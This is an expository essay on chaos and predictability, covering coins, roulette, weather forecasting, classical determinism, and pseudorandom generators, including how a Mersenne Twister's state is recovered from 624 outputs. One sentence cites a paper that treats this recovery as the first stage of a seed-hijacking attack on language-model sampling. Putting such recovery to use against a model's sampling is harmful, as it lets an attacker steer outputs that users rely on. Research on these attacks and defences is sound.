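Chaos is the exponential growth of tiny differences in the starting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a frictionless billiard table that has a rounded obstacle on it. Two balls that start in almost the same state stay close together as they bounce off the straight cushions, but they strike the rounded obstacle at slightly different points and leave it in different directions.

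Suppose the obstacle is a round post of radius r, and the two paths are a small distance δ apart. The balls strike the post at points separated by an angle of about δ/r, so their directions after the bounce differ by about 2δ/r. After the balls travel a further distance l, the gap is about δ(1 + 2l/r). With a post of radius 10 centimetres and a metre of travel between hits, each hit multiplies the gap by about 21. Four hits turn an error of a thousandth of a millimetre into one of about 19 centimetres.

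If the error grows at a rate λ, an initial error δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so large improvements in accuracy add relatively little time. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is ln 2/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds ln 1,000/0.35, or about twenty days. Another twenty days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

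Chaotic motion is still deterministic because, as Bishop points out in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, each exact starting state has only one future. The formula also sets no final limit on how far ahead we can predict, since a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length.

### Tossing a coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed a coin that spins around a horizontal axis through its centre. If the coin leaves the hand at speed u, spins f times a second and lands at the height it started from, it stays in the air for 2u/g seconds and makes 2uf/g turns, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A coin launched at 2.5 metres per second and spinning 20 times a second makes about ten turns, so a 5 per cent increase in either the speed or the spin adds half a turn and reverses the result.

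The error in the number of turns is proportional to the error in the launch and does not grow exponentially, so this coin is not chaotic. It is unpredictable because people cannot repeat a toss accurately enough. Machines can, and *FAQBism* (2018) mentions one that makes a coin land heads every time.

Real coins also wobble. *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, 2007) showed that wobbling favours the side that faced up at the start. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with an arrow that sticks straight out of the coin's starting face. During the flight, the arrow circles the fixed axis of the coin's angular momentum at a constant angle ψ.

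If ψ is 90 degrees, the arrow points upward for half of each circuit. At a smaller angle, the circle still passes through the vertical, where the arrow started, but it no longer reaches all the way down to the opposite point. The arrow then points upward for a larger share of the circuit:

p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot² ψ)

For a vigorous toss, p is also the probability that the coin lands on its starting side. This probability is 51 per cent when ψ is 80 degrees and 61 per cent when ψ is 60 degrees. Below 45 degrees the arrow never points downward, so the coin never turns over, although it seems to tumble. From 27 tosses filmed with a high-speed camera, the three researchers estimated a bias of about 1 percentage point when ordinary people toss a coin.

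*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people with 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, about nine standard deviations above half. They showed heads 50.0 per cent of the time, so the coins themselves were fair.

The bias varied between people. One person's coins landed on their starting side in 60 per cent of 2,800 tosses, while many others showed no clear bias. The bias also faded as people made more tosses, with the estimated same-side rate falling from 51.5 per cent at the beginning to close to 50 per cent after around 10,000. More skilful tossing would explain this, but so might fatigue. The participants knew the hypothesis, and some could have influenced their tosses. Without the four people with the largest bias, the same-side rate was still 50.6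 per cent.

Knowing the starting side therefore gives a small advantage. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a person who used it in a thousand one-dollar bets at even odds would win about 19 dollars on average. Measuring the launch would give far better forecasts, at least until the coin bounced.

### Why ignorance of the toss gives even odds

People differ in how hard they toss a coin, and nobody knows the exact distribution of their launch speeds, yet everyone gets about half heads. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained why using a wheel with narrow, alternating red and black sections, whose final position depends on the initial push. Weak and strong pushes may be much less common than moderate ones, but a push that ends on red is almost exactly as common as the slightly stronger push that ends on the black section beside it. The totals for red and black are therefore nearly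 equal, whatever smooth distribution the pushes have. Mathematicians call this argument the method of arbitrary functions.

For a coin that does not wobble, the sections are half-turns. If the number of turns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a turn, the probability of heads is within half a percentage point of one half, wherever the curve is centered. With a standard deviation of a whole turn, it differs from one half by less than two parts in a billion. Keller's result has the same basis. As Math Tourist's *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021) describes it, half of the possible launch conditions lead to heads and half to tails when the launch speed is large. Wobbling makes the sections unequal, so the bias it causes remains even when the launch varies a lot.

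The method explains why a deterministic device can have stable frequencies that do not depend on anyone's opinion, but not why launch speeds are smoothly spread. A machine that always gives the same push has no such spread, and its coin always lands the same way.

*From the universe to subsystems* (2016) traces the statistics of coin tosses back to the initial state of the universe. In a deterministic universe that state fixes every toss, but almost all possible initial states lead to long series with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails. On this account, the frequencies are an objective consequence of the laws. The weak point is that "almost all" requires a way to compare the sizes of sets of initial states. Many reasonable ways give the same answer, but the laws of motion alone do not rule out that the universe started in one of the rare exceptions.

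### Predicting roulette

Gamblers can try to use physics to predict roulette because casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the croupier has spun the ball. A European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a random bet loses 2.7 per cent of the stake on average.

Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, modelled the ball in stages. It first runs around the outer rim and slows at a roughly constant rate a. It stays against the rim until its angular speed falls to

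ω = √((g/r) tan α)

where r is the radius of the rim and α is the slope of the track. If the ball's present angular speed is ω₀, it will leave the rim after a time (ω₀ − ω)/a. It then spirals inward and hits one of the metal deflectors above the spinning wheel. The same measurements for the wheel tell the gambler which pocket will be underneath at that moment. Up to this point, errors in the measurements cause roughly proportional errors in the forecast. The deflectors and the raised edges between pockets then scatter the ball in ways that the model leaves to chance.

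In a first trial, they timed the ball and wheel by pressing a button at each turn, and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. That is a profit of 18 per cent, but someone guessing blindly would do at least as well more than one time in five. They also recorded 700 spins with a camera mounted above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than expected by chance, a difference significant at the 99 per cent level. Results for most other pockets did not clearly differ from chance, and the researchers concluded that the profit margin was slim.

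Gamblers have had more success with badly levelled wheels. A tilt of 0.2 degrees makes the ball tend to leave the rim on one side, and the American mathematician Edward Thorp estimated that a gambler could expect a profit of 15 per cent on such a wheel, or 44 per cent with a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and colleagues took a computer hidden in a shoe to casinos in Las Vegas. A casino can make spins harder to predict by levelling the wheel or changing how the croupier launches the ball.

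### Is there a limit to weather forecasting?

The formula for the horizon assumes that errors grow at the same rate however small they are. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster. Air moves in eddies of every size, from continental weather systems to gusts, and small eddies change more quickly. An error in the position of a gust soon leads to errors in predicting a cloud, then a storm and eventually the whole weather system.

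An example with illustrative numbers shows why this could set a final limit. In a common theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another takes about 0.63 times as long to change. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres wide to those 2,000 kilometres wide. It would then take about 2.5 days to spread from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, 1.6 days from 250 to 500, and so on. Each improvement in the measurements adds one more, shorter step, but even infinitely many steps add up to only 4/(1 − 0.63), or about eleven days.

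Lorenz's model gave a limit of about two weeks for predicting the largest weather patterns. In later computer simulations, tiny errors first scramble the pattern of rising air and rain clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then spread outward through waves in the air and grow until they affect whole continents, as Selz and Craig describe in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They use "butterfly effect" only for this process, not for chaos in general. The effect doesn't matter much in today's forecasts because their starting errors are too large. Selz and others earlier estimated that it would take over once those errors fell to about 10 per cent of their present size.

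Machine learning has recently challenged this two-week limit. New weather models use neural networks that learn how the atmosphere changes over a few hours from about forty years of reconstructed weather, then apply that step repeatedly. They match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran the GraphCast weather model from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with what had actually happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in data on the starting state, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure and showed some skill up to 33 days.

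The researchers suggest that the large-scale atmosphere may be much more predictable than Lorenz thought. But their method adjusts the starting state using the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict, so it can't be used to make real forecasts. The adjustments could also be compensating for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers put the adjusted starting states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

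Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself. The improvement was similar, so a good match with past weather is not enough to determine whether the starting state or the model was wrong. In another experiment, they changed the starting state only if this improved both models' forecasts, and corrected the remaining error by adjusting GraphCast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 to 10 per cent, so some of the earlier changes to the starting state had probably been corrections for GraphCast's own faults.

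The models also seem to leave out the process that Lorenz described. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that tiny errors grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig's 2026 study tested six machine-learning models with starting differences a thousand times smaller than today's uncertainty. Errors did not grow rapidly in some of the models. In the others, the rapid growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared on a different type of processor.

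Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that, because the training data omit small, fast motions, a network learns their average effect on large weather systems but not the errors they cause. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward by 24 hours or by one hour. Tiny errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

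A version that takes 24 times as many steps might just accumulate more of its own mistakes. Another test therefore used networks trained on a simplified system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables behaved much like today's weather models, even with very short steps. A network given all the variables showed the rapid error growth, but predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately. Slow error growth in a machine-learning model is thus poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

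Vonich and Hakim's strongest point is that they compared their forecasts with real weather rather than a model's, which shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from a suitable start. But they chose that start to fit the weather that followed, and nobody has found a way to identify such a state beforehand. In physics-based simulations that resolve storm clouds, the limit of prediction is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Practical forecasts still fall well short of these limits, although better measurements and models have extended their range over the past fifty years.

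### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they make an ensemble forecast by running a model many times from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts generates 50 such starting states. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain in a town on Friday, the estimated probability of rain there is 30 per cent. Forecasters also correct these figures for known faults in the model, and some models add random variations to represent processes they cannot resolve.

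The spread between the runs shows how far to trust the forecast. On some days the runs stay close together for a week, and on others they separate after two days. Averaging the runs also improves the forecast, because features that differ between runs cancel out and the more predictable ones remain. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that ensembles have some skill up to about 23 days.

These probabilities are degrees of belief based on the measurements and the model. Like the probabilities for Poincaré's wheel, they make sense even if the process is deterministic. Forecasters can still test them, because it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which they gave a 30 per cent probability of rain. A model in which errors grow too slowly would produce too narrow a spread of forecasts, making it overconfident. This is not yet a serious problem for machine-learning models, because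 errors of today's size grow about as fast in them as in physics-based models.

### Can quantum uncertainty decide a coin toss?

Quantum theory does not allow a particle to have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. In a chaotic system, this tiny uncertainty grows like any other. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how quickly it would become visible among colliding balls of mass m and speed v that travel a distance l between collisions. The smallest possible uncertainty in how one ball meets the next is

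Δb = 2√(ħl/(mv))

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For billiard balls of 160 grams that move at one metre per second and travel a metre between collisions, Δb is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width of a proton. Each collision multiplies it by 1 + 2l/r, which is 70 for a ball of radius 2.9 centimetres. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball, and quantum theory no longer determines which ball it will hit next. Bumper cars need 25 collisions. For molecules of air or water, the uncertainty is already significant at the first collision.

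Albrecht and Phillips conclude that every successful use of probability for physical events, including coin tosses, has a quantum origin. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, partly because the protein molecules that control them jostle in water. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that this variation changes a coin's flight by about half a turn, enough to make the result completely uncertain.

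The coin estimate uses unrealistic numbers. It assumes a coin one centimetre wide that leaves the hand at ten metres per second, fast enough to rise about five metres. The formula gives a spin of more than 600 turns a second. At 20 turns a second, the same timing error would change the coin's rotation by only about 0.014 turns and change the result of a few per cent of tosses. Nerve noise could matter more by changing the force of the toss than by changing its timing, but the estimate does not cover this.

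The billiard estimate assumes that the balls keep moving at full speed, but on a real table they usually stop before any ball has had eight such collisions. Bishop adds that physical details can restrict the growth of quantum effects. For example, quantum fluctuations can alter the friction between sliding surfaces only if they are large enough to break molecular bonds and grow quickly enough.

Albrecht and Phillips say that a single example of useful probability without quantum noise would refute their claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested, as a counterexample, betting on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can affect. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness lies in choosing which digit to bet on, and that this choice depends on a brain or a device with quantum noise in it.

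That reply makes the claim hard to refute, since every physical process contains some quantum noise. But the odds don't necessarily depend on that noise. By Poincaré's argument, any smooth variation in the launch makes a coin land heads about half the time, whether the variation comes from quantum events or from ordinary differences between tosses.

The argument for randomness is stronger for the weather. If Lorenz was right, quantum uncertainty in the motion of air molecules would grow into different weather patterns within a few weeks. Next month's weather would then be fixed only if something, perhaps a hidden variable, also fixes the results of quantum events.

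### Is classical physics deterministic?

Classical physics itself, without any quantum effects, has cases where the future seems to be open. The best known is Norton's dome, on which a ball at rest can start to slide for no reason. The top of the dome is at r = 0, where r is the distance from the top measured along the surface. In suitable units, the surface at r lies below the top by

h = (2/(3g)) r^(3/2)

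The slope is then √r/g. Gravity pulls the ball along the surface with an acceleration of g times the slope, so Newton's second law gives

d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 for ever. The other is r = 0 until some moment T, and after that

r = (t − T)⁴/144

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. At time T, the ball's position, speed and acceleration are all zero, so nothing pushes it off the top.

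Reversing time makes this less strange. Someone at the bottom could roll the ball upward at exactly the right speed for it to stop at the top. On an ordinary round dome, the ball would take forever to get there. On Norton's dome, it arrives in a finite time and can then stay there for any length of time. Newton's laws also allow the same motion in reverse.

The theorem that guarantees a unique solution requires the force to change at a limited rate as the ball moves. Here the force is proportional to √r, whose rate of change is infinite at the top. The philosopher David Malament noted in 2007 that the surface's curvature is also infinite at that point, so a ball that passed the top at any speed would leave the surface. He also pointed out that physicists have no agreed definition of a Newtonian system, so whether the dome is a genuine failure of determinism depends on the definition. No real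 dome could have that shape, since atoms would make its top uneven. Bishop describes a similar problem without a dome, in which a force proportional to the square root of a particle's speed also allows a resting particle to start moving at any time.

Determinism also fails for point-sized masses under Newtonian gravity. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that five such masses can throw one another infinitely far away in a finite time. The energy comes from their gravitational potential energy, which has no lower limit because points can approach as closely as they like. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which objects that philosophers call "space invaders" appear from infinitely far away without any earlier state of the world having contained them. Space invaders depend on point-sized masses and unlimited speed, and special relativity rules them out because nothing can travel faster than light.

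The Swiss physicist Nicolas Gisin has a more general objection, which applies even to a billiard table. Classical physics describes each ball's position with real numbers, and almost every real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Gisin argues that a finite region of space cannot hold infinite information, so the later digits do not exist until they affect the balls' motion.

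In chaotic motion, the distant decimal digits of the starting position soon affect the outcome. In Albrecht and Phillips's example of colliding billiard balls, the result of each collision depends on nearly two more digits than the one before, so the result of the fiftieth depends on roughly the ninetieth digit. If that digit does not yet have a definite value, the result is also undetermined. Gisin concludes that determinism came from the mathematics used to describe positions and was never a finding of classical physics.

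Defenders of determinism can answer that a position is where the ball is, and that the infinite string of digits belongs to the description. A ball exactly a third of the way along a table has the endless decimal position 0.333…, which becomes 1 if the unit is a third of the table. Changing the unit works here because the digits follow a rule. For nearly all positions, no unit of computable length would make the digits finite, so Gisin's argument depends on his premise about information, which is not part of Newton's theory. His version of classical physics, in which new digits appear by chance, also makes the same testable predictions as Newton's.

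## Does a fixed seed make a computation predictable?

A program that produces random-looking numbers is predictable for anyone who has the program and its starting value, the seed. Nobody can measure a tossed coin or the atmosphere exactly, but a program's starting state is a finite list of digits that anyone can copy without error. Someone without the seed can sometimes work it out from the output. Even with the seed, it may not be possible to repeat a run, because the result may depend on other things as well.

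### A generator worked by hand

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The American mathematician Derrick Lehmer proposed one of the simplest kinds, the linear congruential generator, in 1949. It stores one number s, called its state, and calculates the next state s′ by the rule

s′ = (as + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. Take a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and the seed 7. Then 5 × 7 + 3 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. The next step gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. Continuing in this way produces

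7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, …

Anyone who starts from 7 gets the same list. After sixteen steps the state is 7 again, and the sequence repeats because each state determines the next. Any choice of constants leads to a repeat within sixteen steps, because there are only sixteen possible states. In general, a generator with an n-bit state repeats after at most 2ⁿ steps. Bad constants make it repeat much sooner. With 4 in place of 5, the sequence goes from 7 to 15 and stays there.

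An observer who knows only m can find a and c from three consecutive outputs. The outputs 7, 6 and 1 mean that 7a + c leaves remainder 6 when divided by m, and 6a + c leaves remainder 1. Subtracting gives a = 5, and then c must be 3. The outputs also alternate between odd and even, and their second-to-last binary digit repeats every four steps. If each number is plotted against its successor, all sixteen points lie on five parallel lines. George Marsaglia showed that every linear congruential generator has a structure of this kind, as Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*. Practical versions have far larger states and usually output only the leading digits, which hides the patterns without removing them.

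### Reading the state of the Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura introduced in 1998, generates the random numbers in Python's standard library and in many other programs. Its state is a list of 624 32-bit numbers (19,968 bits) and a counter that marks the current place in the list. Each new number depends on the ones 624, 623 and 227 places back, but on only one bit of the oldest, so 31 of the 19,968 bits have no effect on what follows. With the other 19,937 bits, the sequence repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, a number with about 6,000 digits.

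Despite this enormous period, an observer who sees 624 consecutive outputs can compute all the rest. Each output is one number from the list with its bits scrambled, and the observer can reverse the scrambling. For example, one step shifts a copy of the number 11 places to the right and flips every bit of the original where the copy has a 1. The top 11 bits stay the same, because the shifted copy has only zeros there. The observer uses them to restore the next 11 bits, then uses those to restore the last 10. After 624 outputs the observer has the whole list and can run the same program forward. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes this recovery as the first stage of an attack.

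A small seed makes prediction easier still. A program that starts the Mersenne Twister from a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences. An ordinary computer can try every seed within hours, and a few outputs are enough to identify the right one.

### The next-bit test

A cryptographic generator must be unpredictable even to an observer who knows the program and has seen all the earlier output. It usually has to pass the next-bit test, which means that no feasible program can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over blind guessing, which is right half the time. A program is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length k, such as k² or k³. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other fraction of this form.

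The computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes this test exactly when no feasible program can tell its output from true coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) contrasts this standard with Martin-Löf's, which also covers tests that are too slow to use. Every pseudorandom sequence fails one of these slow tests, because a program with unlimited time could try every seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try in practice. If physical chance events came from such a generator, they would be equally hard to tell from real chance.

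Nobody has proved that any generator passes the next-bit test. Checking whether a given seed produces a given output is quick, so if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, finding the seed would be quick too. A proof that a generator passes the test would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is a famous open problem. Cryptographers instead assume that specific problems, such as factoring large numbers, have no fast solution. The evidence for these assumptions is that many capable people have looked for fast methods and failed to find any.

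### What statistical tests can miss

Most scientific software uses faster generators that are not designed to be secure. Programmers check them with batteries of statistical tests. A frequency test checks whether all values appear equally often, a serial test examines neighbouring numbers, and a gap test examines the intervals between appearances of a given value. Marsaglia released a battery called Diehard in 1996. The largest battery in common use, BigCrush, is part of TestU01, a collection by Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard.

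A predictable generator can pass all of these. A linear congruential generator with an 88-bit state passes BigCrush, according to Tao and Barkeshli (2025) in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. But mathematicians have known since the 1980s how to recover such a state from partial output. A battery contains a fixed list of tests, while the next-bit test covers every feasible program, including ones nobody has written.

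Numbers from a physical process can also pass the tests, but they become predictable once someone publishes them, as the RAND Corporation did in 1955 with a book of a million digits from an electronic roulette wheel.

### The seeds behind the US elliptic curves

In October 2026 an internal version of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, settled an old question about where a set of random-looking numbers came from. The numbers are part of a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Cook (2026) explains the background in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The standard uses curves of the form

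y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number. Points on a curve can be combined quickly, but for nearly all values of b nobody knows a fast way to reverse the calculation. Someone who knew of a rare class of weak curves could pick b to fall in it.

To guard against this, the standard publishes a 160-bit string, called a seed, for each curve and derives b by hashing it. A hash is a fixed scrambling function whose output nobody can control. But a designer could have tried many seeds and kept one that led to a weak curve. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted them in 2000. Suspicion grew because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who knew a secret number could use some of that generator's output to calculate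 the rest, which remained unpredictable to everyone else.

The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee. In an email quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he recalled hashing a joke message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators looked for the message without success.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude tested a different idea. Some of the strings, used for a related family of curves, had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 cases. A 1990s generator in the C programming language produces this pattern because it outputs 31 bits at a time. This generator is linear congruential, with a 48-bit state, multiplier a = 25,214,903,917 and increment c = 11.

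The strings for the curves in the equation above contained only one byte from each step, a sixth of the state. Lattice reduction, a standard technique, recovers the missing bits from several of these bytes. The generator has only 2⁴⁸ states, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible strings, and the match therefore cannot be a coincidence.

Claude then ran the generator backwards. In the generator with m = 16, the previous state is 13(s′ − 3) mod 16, which takes 6 back to 7. The 48-bit generator's starting state is recognisable because the top 32 bits hold the seed and the bottom 16 hold a fixed number. The seeds turned out to be clock readings, in seconds since 1970, from between May 1997 and April 1998.

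The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. Valsorda (2026) wrote a separate program to check the result and published the details in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The string for P-256, the best known of the curves, comes from a run that started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 Universal Time. The NSA's program took twenty bytes at a time from the generator and tried each group as a candidate, and the 1,842nd produced P-256.

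The 876th candidate in the same run also gave a suitable curve, but the NSA did not publish it. Over all the runs, the NSA skipped about half of the suitable candidates, and the reason remains unexplained. Valsorda therefore calculated that a dishonest designer who could choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates would have had about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to produce a curve from a hypothetical weak class, but it needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many choices.

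The P-256 string takes 160 bits to write out, but it can be described by a clock reading and a candidate number, which together take about 43 bits. Nobody found this shorter description for 26 years.

### Neural networks that learn to predict

Claude found the generator by guessing which program had been used and doing the algebra. Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict a generator's output from its earlier output alone. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to continue sequences from linear congruential generators. For a fixed m of up to 2³², they did so even with values of a and c that were absent from the training data.

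Tao and Barkeshli tried a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which scramble the state before output. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses one by default. With 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs, a single network trained on four variants predicted the next output more than 90 per cent of the time after seeing 512 outputs, compared with 1 time in 256 for blind guessing. Networks trained on only one variant were almost perfect after 128 outputs.

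In another test, the network was given only the top bit of each state of a linear congruential generator. After about 256 bits, it still predicted the next bit correctly 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy tended to jump when the number of outputs passed a power of two, as one would expect if the networks exploit the short cycles of the low bits.

The number of outputs that a network needed grew as √m/2, reaching 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest in the experiments. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state, so at the same rate a network would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion. From 20 bits upwards, the networks learned only after being trained on smaller generators, and the largest data set contained about five billion numbers. The networks worked without being given a or c, whereas the published attacks on this family assume that the attacker knows a.

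A neural network adds little to predicting the Mersenne Twister, whose algebraic rule is already known. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy in simulating the generator, but *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) argues that such a network only relearns the rule and is no faster. In an earlier experiment that the 2026 paper discusses, the trained network gave almost no weight to 31 bits of the oldest input number, the same 31 bits that the rule does not use. None of these results concerns a cryptographic generator.

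### Why the same seed can give a different run

People who know the seed often cannot repeat a calculation exactly. The seed fixes at most the random numbers, and sometimes not even those. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple graphics processor produce three different sequences from the same seed, because each has its own generator. Bertrand and colleagues copied the generator's complete state between software libraries, which should remove this problem, but PyTorch's version of the Philox generator still did not match the original algorithm. PyTorch is a popular machine-learning library.

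Timing can also change which random numbers each part of a computation uses. *Refined, Reliable and Reproducible* (2026) describes a program that searches for large empty regions in the universe. The program splits its work among several threads that run at the same time, each with its own stream of random numbers. With dynamic scheduling, a thread that finishes early takes the next piece of work, so tiny differences in speed decide which stream each piece uses. Assigning the pieces in advance makes the run repeatable, but only with the same number of processes and threads.

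Rounding causes differences even without random numbers. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

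Graphics processors share long sums among many threads, and on some tasks the order in which the threads finish varies from run to run. *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025) gives this as the reason astrophysical simulations on such processors are hard to repeat bit for bit. The differences usually start in the last digit, but chaos can make them grow. To control them, *Variability in Cosmological Hydrodynamical Simulations* (2026) uses the same compiler, software library versions and processor model for all its simulations.

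Hardware faults are rarer. A particle from a cosmic ray shower can flip a bit in a computer's memory, so a program's result occasionally depends on background radiation. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2¹², an amount that a single flipped bit could add, and a cosmic ray is the usually suspected cause.

Small differences can spread far in a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A seeded random number generator usually picks the next token from these options. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

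Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the processor divides its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. When the researchers kept the order of the sums the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. With this change, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

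In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how models' exam scores varied at temperature zero across 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. In a 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's score on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Neither varied in 32-bit arithmetic.

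Two tokens are often so close in probability that rounding decides between them. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know". Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

Thinking Machines points out that the server can be deterministic, always giving the same answers to the same set of requests. A single user still cannot predict the answer, because other people's requests are part of the state. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats a fixed seed, which controls the choice of tokens, and repeatable arithmetic as separate requirements.

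With enough care, a large computation can give identical results on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, adding numbers in a fixed order and applying the same rounding rules on all hardware. Their generator calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers do not depend on how the processors divide the work. Anyone can recompute a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published result bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that the obstacles to repeating large models exactly are engineering problems, not fundamental limits.

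### When a good generator spoils a simulation

A repeatable simulation can still be wrong if its random numbers contain a pattern that affects the result. In a well-known case from 1992, the physicists Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong simulated a simple model of a magnet, a grid of atoms that each point up or down. The model's exact solution is known, so they could check their answers.

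An efficient way to simulate a magnet is to start from one atom, gather a cluster of neighbours that point the same way, and flip the whole cluster. At the temperature where the magnet loses its magnetisation, each such neighbour joins the cluster if a random number between 0 and 1 is below about 0.586. In one study that used this method, a well-regarded random number generator gave results that were wrong by much more than the statistical error. A simple linear congruential generator with well-known defects did better.

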